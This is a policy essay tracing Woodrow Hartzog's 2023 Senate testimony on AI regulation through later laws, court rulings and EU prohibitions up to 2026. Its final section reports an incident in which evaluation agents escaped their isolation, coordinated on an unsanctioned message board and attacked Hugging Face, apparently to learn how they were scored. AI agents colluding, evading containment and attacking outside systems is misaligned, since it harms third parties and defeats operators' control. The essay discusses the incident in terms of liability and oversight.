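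Hartzog developed the case against facial recognition with Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), they argued that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance because nobody can know what others will later do with the data. They also argued that people share an interest in walking down a street without strangers identifying them, and that one person cannot consent to give that up for everyone else. In his testimony, Hartzog added that lawmakers and industry had responded to facial recognition with transparency, ethical principles, bias mitigation and consent, while companies kept scraping photographs from the web. He expected some competitor to release the technology even if Facebook and Google held it back.

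Hawley gave an example that supports this account. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces, without the consent of the people in it, and withdrew it three years later. Hawley said China had used it to train facial recognition software. Smith said he was not familiar with that and attributed China's lead in facial recognition to the data it collects from 1.4 billion people. He added that if the United States had to choose a field not to lead in, facial recognition would be on his list.

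Hartzog acknowledged that there was "room for debate" about whether face surveillance could ever be safe. His argument is strongest for cameras that identify everyone who passes, because people can hardly avoid showing their faces in public, and weaker for narrow uses, such as checking a traveler against a passport photograph. The case for banning narrow uses depends on the prediction that they will expand, and he gave little evidence in his testimony of how often that happens.

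Dally objected that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle." He said that researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can send software abroad, and no country or company controls a chokepoint. He told Ossoff that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. He told Blumenthal that if American companies could not sell their chips abroad, customers would buy others, programmers would write software for those, and leadership of the field would move elsewhere. NVIDIA had an obvious interest in this argument, though it could still be correct.

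Hartzog had written that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube." When Blumenthal raised export controls, Hartzog said that the United States should lead by example and that "we don't win the race to violate human rights."

Both metaphors are exaggerated. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But a police department that gets facial recognition software from abroad still needs cameras, a budget and permission to use it, and Congress can affect all three. The practices on Hartzog's list are mostly things that organizations do to people in the United States, and Dally himself thought regulation should focus on use and deployment. His objection is stronger against Hartzog's wider demand that lawmakers ask whether some systems should exist at all.

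Ossoff gave the example of a model that could help a relatively unsophisticated person create a biological weapon. Once a developer had trained it, he said, someone could load it onto an offline device, and policing that would take an almost inconceivable level of surveillance. Hartzog agreed and said he worried about "a level of surveillance that we've never before seen" in an attempt to capture the whole chain of AI, which he called "simply not possible."

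Hartzog's honest answer showed a limit to his bans. Employees, journalists and courts can often find out when an employer or a police force uses a prohibited system, and he wanted stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who look for abuses. But if a single hidden copy of a system is enough to cause a catastrophe, finding some of the copies does not help much, and he proposed nothing else for that case.

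### Who needs a license?

All three witnesses could accept some form of licensing, but for different reasons. Smith compared advanced models to aircraft, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. In his view, the developer of a future "GPT-12" would need a license before releasing the model, but Microsoft would not need another each time it added the model to an Office product. Developers might also have to tell a regulator when they began and finished training a model. Smith thought industry standards and international coordination would keep the process from becoming too slow.

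Blumenthal liked the comparison and noted that airlines around the world had looked to the United States to redesign and approve the Boeing 737 MAX. The example is awkward because the FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it first certified the plane, before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend at least as much on the companies it licensed, because they employ many of the people who understand the models.

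Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Smith admitted that the question was hard and imagined an academic who builds a small open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create the next pandemic virus. A rule aimed at the biggest models would miss it, but a rule that covered everyone might leave only a few large companies able to get a license. Dally worried for academics and entrepreneurs with good ideas, and he preferred to regulate by application. He said a system that chooses medical procedures needs oversight, while one that controls a building's temperature mostly does not. That approach works for deployers but gives less guidance to the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

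Hartzog wanted companies to justify a system before releasing it, an approach he took from the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale. For example, a camera network that identified every passerby without error might pass a safety test like Smith's, but under Hartzog's approach its maker would also have to justify identifying them all.

Hartzog went too far in asking companies to prove that their systems "will not harm us," since no developer of a general-purpose model could do that. Even the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. A workable version of Hartzog's license would probably also have to weigh harms against benefits, a test he wanted to remove from the FTC Act, but with the burden of proof on the company.

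### Deepfakes and the First Amendment

Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators had introduced a bill that day to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. When Klobuchar asked Hartzog about it, he said that, subject to constitutional protections for free expression, "bright-line rules and prohibitions around such deceptive ads are critical." He suggested also covering practices that exploit people's desire to believe.

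When Blumenthal later asked about banning AI-generated content or labeling it, Dally preferred disclosure because he considered the content speech and thought a ban would set a dangerous precedent. Smith said that the Russian government had no First Amendment rights, but that if someone made a video falsely showing a candidate saying something, relabeling it was probably more reasonable than removing it. Hartzog considered disclosure alone a half measure, but said he too was nervous about banning "all forms of speech," especially political speech.

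The two answers are compatible if he supported a narrow ban on deceptive advertisements and opposed a broad ban on synthetic political speech, but he never said where the line between them was. He had been just as cautious when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether people have a right to know when content comes from AI. Hartzog first said it depended on the context and on whether the person was vulnerable, then eventually said yes, for many contexts. These were sensible answers, but they show how hard it can be to write a bright-line rule about speech, even for someone who recommends such rules.

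A year later, California tried a narrow ban with AB 2839, which prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing election communications that contained certain deceptive content. The law applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 17, 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. In his testimony, Hartzog had joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups in calling for bright-line rules. The center filed a brief defending the California law, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025).

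When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) ruled against California, holding that AB 2839 failed this test. The judge could not save any part of the law, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law, also on First Amendment grounds, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

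These rulings do not bind every court, and a federal ban might do better with a different exception for satire, since California's AB 2839 allowed satire only with a label. But the California law failed even though it was limited to malicious conduct around elections, so Hartzog was right to be nervous. By the 2026 midterms, there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

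Hartzog's other suggestion, to go after the platforms and advertising that spread such lies, faces a different obstacle, Section 230. A second California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. Mendez struck it down because Section 230 overrides it, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports, and California asked the Ninth Circuit to revive it. Congress could amend Section 230, which no state can do. But Kohls's side argues that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, and if the courts agree, such a law would be invalid even if Congress amended Section 230. A limit on how platforms use personal data to target advertising might be easier to defend, because it would not require platforms to judge what a candidate really said.

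## What became of the argument, 2023 to 2026

The testimony grew into a law review article, *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards, Durrie and Francis. It circulated as a draft in 2025 and appeared in the *Florida Law Review* in January 2026. The article repeats much of the testimony but is more selective about which half measures deserve support.

Hartzog and colleagues now describe transparency and bias mitigation as "foundational and stackable," meaning legislators should adopt them and then add enforceable duties and prohibitions. They call codes of ethics "ineffective." The testimony had treated all three measures as necessary.

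Hartzog and colleagues also consider most study committees ineffective. State legislators introduced dozens of bills in 2024 to create AI commissions and task forces, and they suspect that many were a way to take credit for acting. They acknowledge one success, a Connecticut working group that helped produce Senate Bill 2, which included a duty of care. The bill passed the state senate in 2024 but died under threat of a veto.

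The criticism still applies. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock proposed a federal commission of 17 experts to advise Congress on the ethics of AI and other technologies. It puts the cost at $2 million a year. Congress had already been holding hearings on AI for three years, so a lack of advice was probably not the main obstacle to legislation.

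The article also adds privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations use data while revealing less about the people it describes. These help when the danger is disclosure, but not when the system's purpose is harmful. Suppose an employer's software reads workers' moods from their webcams and processes the video on each laptop. No images leave the laptop, but the employer still gets the mood scores.

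Hartzog and colleagues call for letting injured people sue without waiting for a regulator, and for holding executives personally liable. They cite the FTC's order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly, which placed continuing obligations on its chief executive as well as the company. They are less sure about licensing. In a footnote, they write that their call for testing before release is "not necessarily an endorsement of an AI license system," but two pages later they write that licensing could be "a powerful correction" to harmful business models.

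Hartzog and Silbey's recent *How AI Destroys Institutions* is gloomier and shifts the focus from users to universities, the press and the rule of law. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they argue that AI erodes the expertise and human connection that give such institutions their legitimacy, and that it mostly does so while working as intended. If they are right, a duty of loyalty would not be enough, because a newspaper or a court can decay without any company betraying a particular user.

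### Congress and the White House

By December 2026, Congress had not enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley framework or its licensing system, and the two senators had moved on to narrower bills. A July 2025 bill would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without express consent. A September 2025 bill, the closest of these to a licensing law, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before deploying them. Hawley also joined Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois on the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design, much as Hartzog had recommended.

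Their GUARD Act is clearly connected to the hearing, where Hawley wanted Microsoft to keep children under 18 off its chatbot. The bill would prohibit minors from using AI companions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). This is a bright-line rule, but enforcing it means checking adults' ages too, so companies would collect more sensitive data about everyone. It also would not protect lonely adults whose companion chatbots keep them talking for three hours a night.

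Other members of Congress have proposed duties of care. Blackburn, who asked Hartzog about surveillance in 2023, included a duty of care for chatbots in a broader AI bill, as Tech Policy Press's *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* notes.

A House bill introduced in July 2026, the People-First Chatbot Act, goes further on liability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center helped write the model bill behind it (EPIC, 2026). That model, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. It would also ban using conversations to target advertisements, and forbid profiling a user's personality or behavior beyond what the user's request requires.

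Although the profiling rule doesn't mention loyalty, it would stop the companion chatbot company from detecting and exploiting loneliness. But it probably wouldn't stop a company from tuning its chatbot to lengthen everyone's sessions without profiling anyone. A general duty of loyalty is meant to cover such cases.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that month, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor," that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The six included NVIDIA, Dally's employer, but not Microsoft. The deadline implemented an accord that companies had signed with President Trump in September. An outside auditor can examine more than a typical ethics board can, but an accord without legal penalties still has the main weakness Hartzog sees in codes of ethics.

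### State laws

States passed AI laws while Congress debated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 added that threshold, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

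These laws rest mainly on measures that Hartzog considers insufficient, but they are stronger than the codes of ethics he criticized in 2023. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. This gives its promises legal force, but letting the developer decide what to promise weakens the law. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as Hartzog had asked Congress to do.

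In 2025, New York's legislature passed a firmer bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the amended law dropped the prohibition but kept the bill's disclosure requirements.

Colorado also dropped its duty of care. SB 24-205, signed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which relies instead on notices, explanations and human review.

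Even the original duty was weaker than it sounded, because Colorado would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had completed the required assessments and disclosures. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 had a similar presumption, which Hartzog and colleagues describe without criticism. They should have been more worried, since it gives companies a reason to treat a flexible duty as a checklist.

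Legislators have been more willing to restrict chatbots. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and listed 16 enacted laws by late August. Some of these laws restrict techniques that prolong conversations, such as discouraging breaks or rewarding users for staying. Such specific rules against disloyal design are the second step of Hartzog and Richards's "loyalty two-step."

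Most of the stronger protections cover only minors. New York requires operators to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a person, but a lonely adult might not see the reminder until the conversation is ending. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is one of the few that allow private lawsuits. IAPP's *A View from DC* discusses these lawsuits as a new risk for companies.

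No enacted American law appears to impose a general duty of loyalty on AI companies. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills last updated in May 2026, gives the label "Duty of Loyalty" to only one bill, North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, which had not passed. The bill would also require a license for chatbots that deal substantially with health information, and it was still in committee in March 2026, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026).

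The North Carolina bill would prohibit chatbot design that significantly conflicts with "trusting parties' best interests," according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*. It then adds duties for particular situations, including emergencies and emotional dependence. The wording and structure closely resemble Hartzog and Richards's proposal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters knew the two scholars' work.

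### Europe's prohibitions

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Hartzog's list of bans. Its prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, and fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission had proposed bans on social scoring and real-time biometric identification in 2021, before Hartzog testified, so the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced the law.

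| Practice Hartzog would ban | What the AI Act prohibits | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and other settings such as shops |
| Unconstrained facial recognition | Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or security footage | Facial recognition that uses other databases |
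| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts of where crime will happen, and tools that support a human assessment based on facts |
| Remote biometric identification in social spaces | Real-time use by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, suspects in serious crimes, and later searches of recordings |
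| Social scoring | Scores that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context | Ordinary, lawful evaluations such as credit checks |
| Fully automated hiring and firing | No specific ban | Hiring software, which the Act classes as "high-risk" and regulates separately |

European data protection law partly fills the gap on hiring by giving people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by software. One exception is explicit consent, which job applicants may feel unable to refuse.

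The list shows that a legislature can write bright-line rules about AI, but also how much negotiation narrows them. The police exceptions are the most important example, because searching for a missing child in real time requires much of the same equipment as watching everybody. The Act requires authorization for each use, so Europe relies on procedure to limit a power that Hartzog would not grant.

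The AI Act also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behavior in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. This resembles the ban on abusive practices that Hartzog wanted. It might protect the lonely chatbot user, but unlike a duty of loyalty, it would require a lawyer to show that loneliness counts as a social situation and that three hours a night with a chatbot is likely to cause significant harm.

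Even the EU relies heavily on disclosure for frontier models. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the scope of that obligation is legally uncertain.

### Why legislators started with disclosure

California shows why disclosure appealed to legislators. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended transparency partly to gather evidence. SB 53 followed a few months later. Its supporters could argue that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked, that incident reports would help regulators find out, and that a modest law was better than another veto.

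Industry groups make a similar case for assessments. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) spoke to Illinois senators on behalf of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. She supported mandatory risk management programs and impact assessments for high-risk uses, but opposed outside audits because no professional body certifies AI auditors and an audit can expose trade secrets or personal data. New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that her concern about certification is reasonable.

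Pensyl also opposed product liability, which can make a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. She argued that a developer may build a system that works well for one purpose, and a customer may then use it for another. She preferred a duty of care, especially with a list of steps that companies can take to satisfy it, and wanted only the state attorney general to enforce the law. That would give companies more certainty, but it would leave an injured person dependent on one office's budget and priorities.

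Loyalty has also drawn criticism. In *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, used North Carolina's bill as an example of a "sweeping" approach. It preferred disclosure and limits on reward systems that keep people online. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that laws written for new technologies tend to protect established companies and discourage experiments.

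Hartzog and colleagues reply that lawmakers do not need to predict the technology. The law against unfair and deceptive practices is almost a century old, and the FTC has applied it to false advertising, privacy policies and poor data security. They also distrust appeals to innovation, which companies describe as unstoppable when they launch a product but fragile when someone proposes a rule. In response to a question from the NTIA, they said that accountability practices could not have a meaningful impact without legal standards.

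That answer is too strong, because companies quickly improved their facial analysis software after *Gender Shades*. But the reply about old, flexible laws is good and weakens the case for waiting. Hartzog and colleagues say less about small companies. Specific rules are easier to follow than general standards, so the cost to small firms is a better objection to a general duty of loyalty than to bright-line rules.

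California also offers a test of Hartzog's claim that weak laws can displace strong ones. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, a chatbot bill that required disclosures, protocols for users in crisis and some protections for children. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, as Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) summarizes it. He said the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

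The veto was probably easier because there was a milder bill to sign, which supports Hartzog. But legislators did not conclude that they had done enough, and they returned in 2026 with new bills on children and chatbots. Public Citizen classed one of these as protecting minors from manipulative features and recorded that it had passed the state senate by May.

### Extinction and the Hugging Face attack

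Hartzog and colleagues distinguish two "existential" questions. One is whether superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, which they call a "red herring" that distracts from present harms. The other is whether a particular AI system should exist at all, which they think lawmakers neglect. They quote Hartzog's earlier essay *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, which dismissed the idea of runaway automation and argued that if AI does cause existential harm, "industry will be the engine," with governments helping or failing to pay attention.

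The worry about distraction looks weaker after 2026. While legislators who feared catastrophe passed laws on frontier developers, others introduced nearly a hundred bills on chatbots. If anything, the chatbot laws contain firmer restrictions than the frontier laws.

The claim about runaway automation has fared worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An August report by METR, an independent evaluator, "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

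OpenAI had not asked the agents to organize themselves or attack another company, and the isolation meant to prevent such coordination failed. The attack is an example of automation escaping its operators' control, which makes that danger hard to keep dismissing as a distraction. It was far from an extinction event, though, and does not show that one is likely. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports that the attack was serious enough for scholars at Harvard to debate how government should respond.

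Hartzog's emphasis on industry still has force. OpenAI built the agents, designed the evaluation and chose the safeguards. California sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards." The court has not yet ruled on that claim. But a company can be responsible for a system that escapes its control, just as the owner of a badly built dam is responsible for a flood. Hartzog therefore did not need to choose between industry and runaway automation.

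California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves in civil suits by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes this defense in its account of the state's new AI laws. The law fits Hartzog's view that people are responsible for the design choices they make.

Of Hartzog's remedies, a duty of loyalty would be of little use against this kind of attack, because Hugging Face was not a user who had trusted OpenAI's agents. A duty of care fits much better. Licensing would help only if it applied before a model was evaluated, since the agents attacked during an evaluation. The license Smith described in 2023 would have applied later, when a company wanted to release a model.
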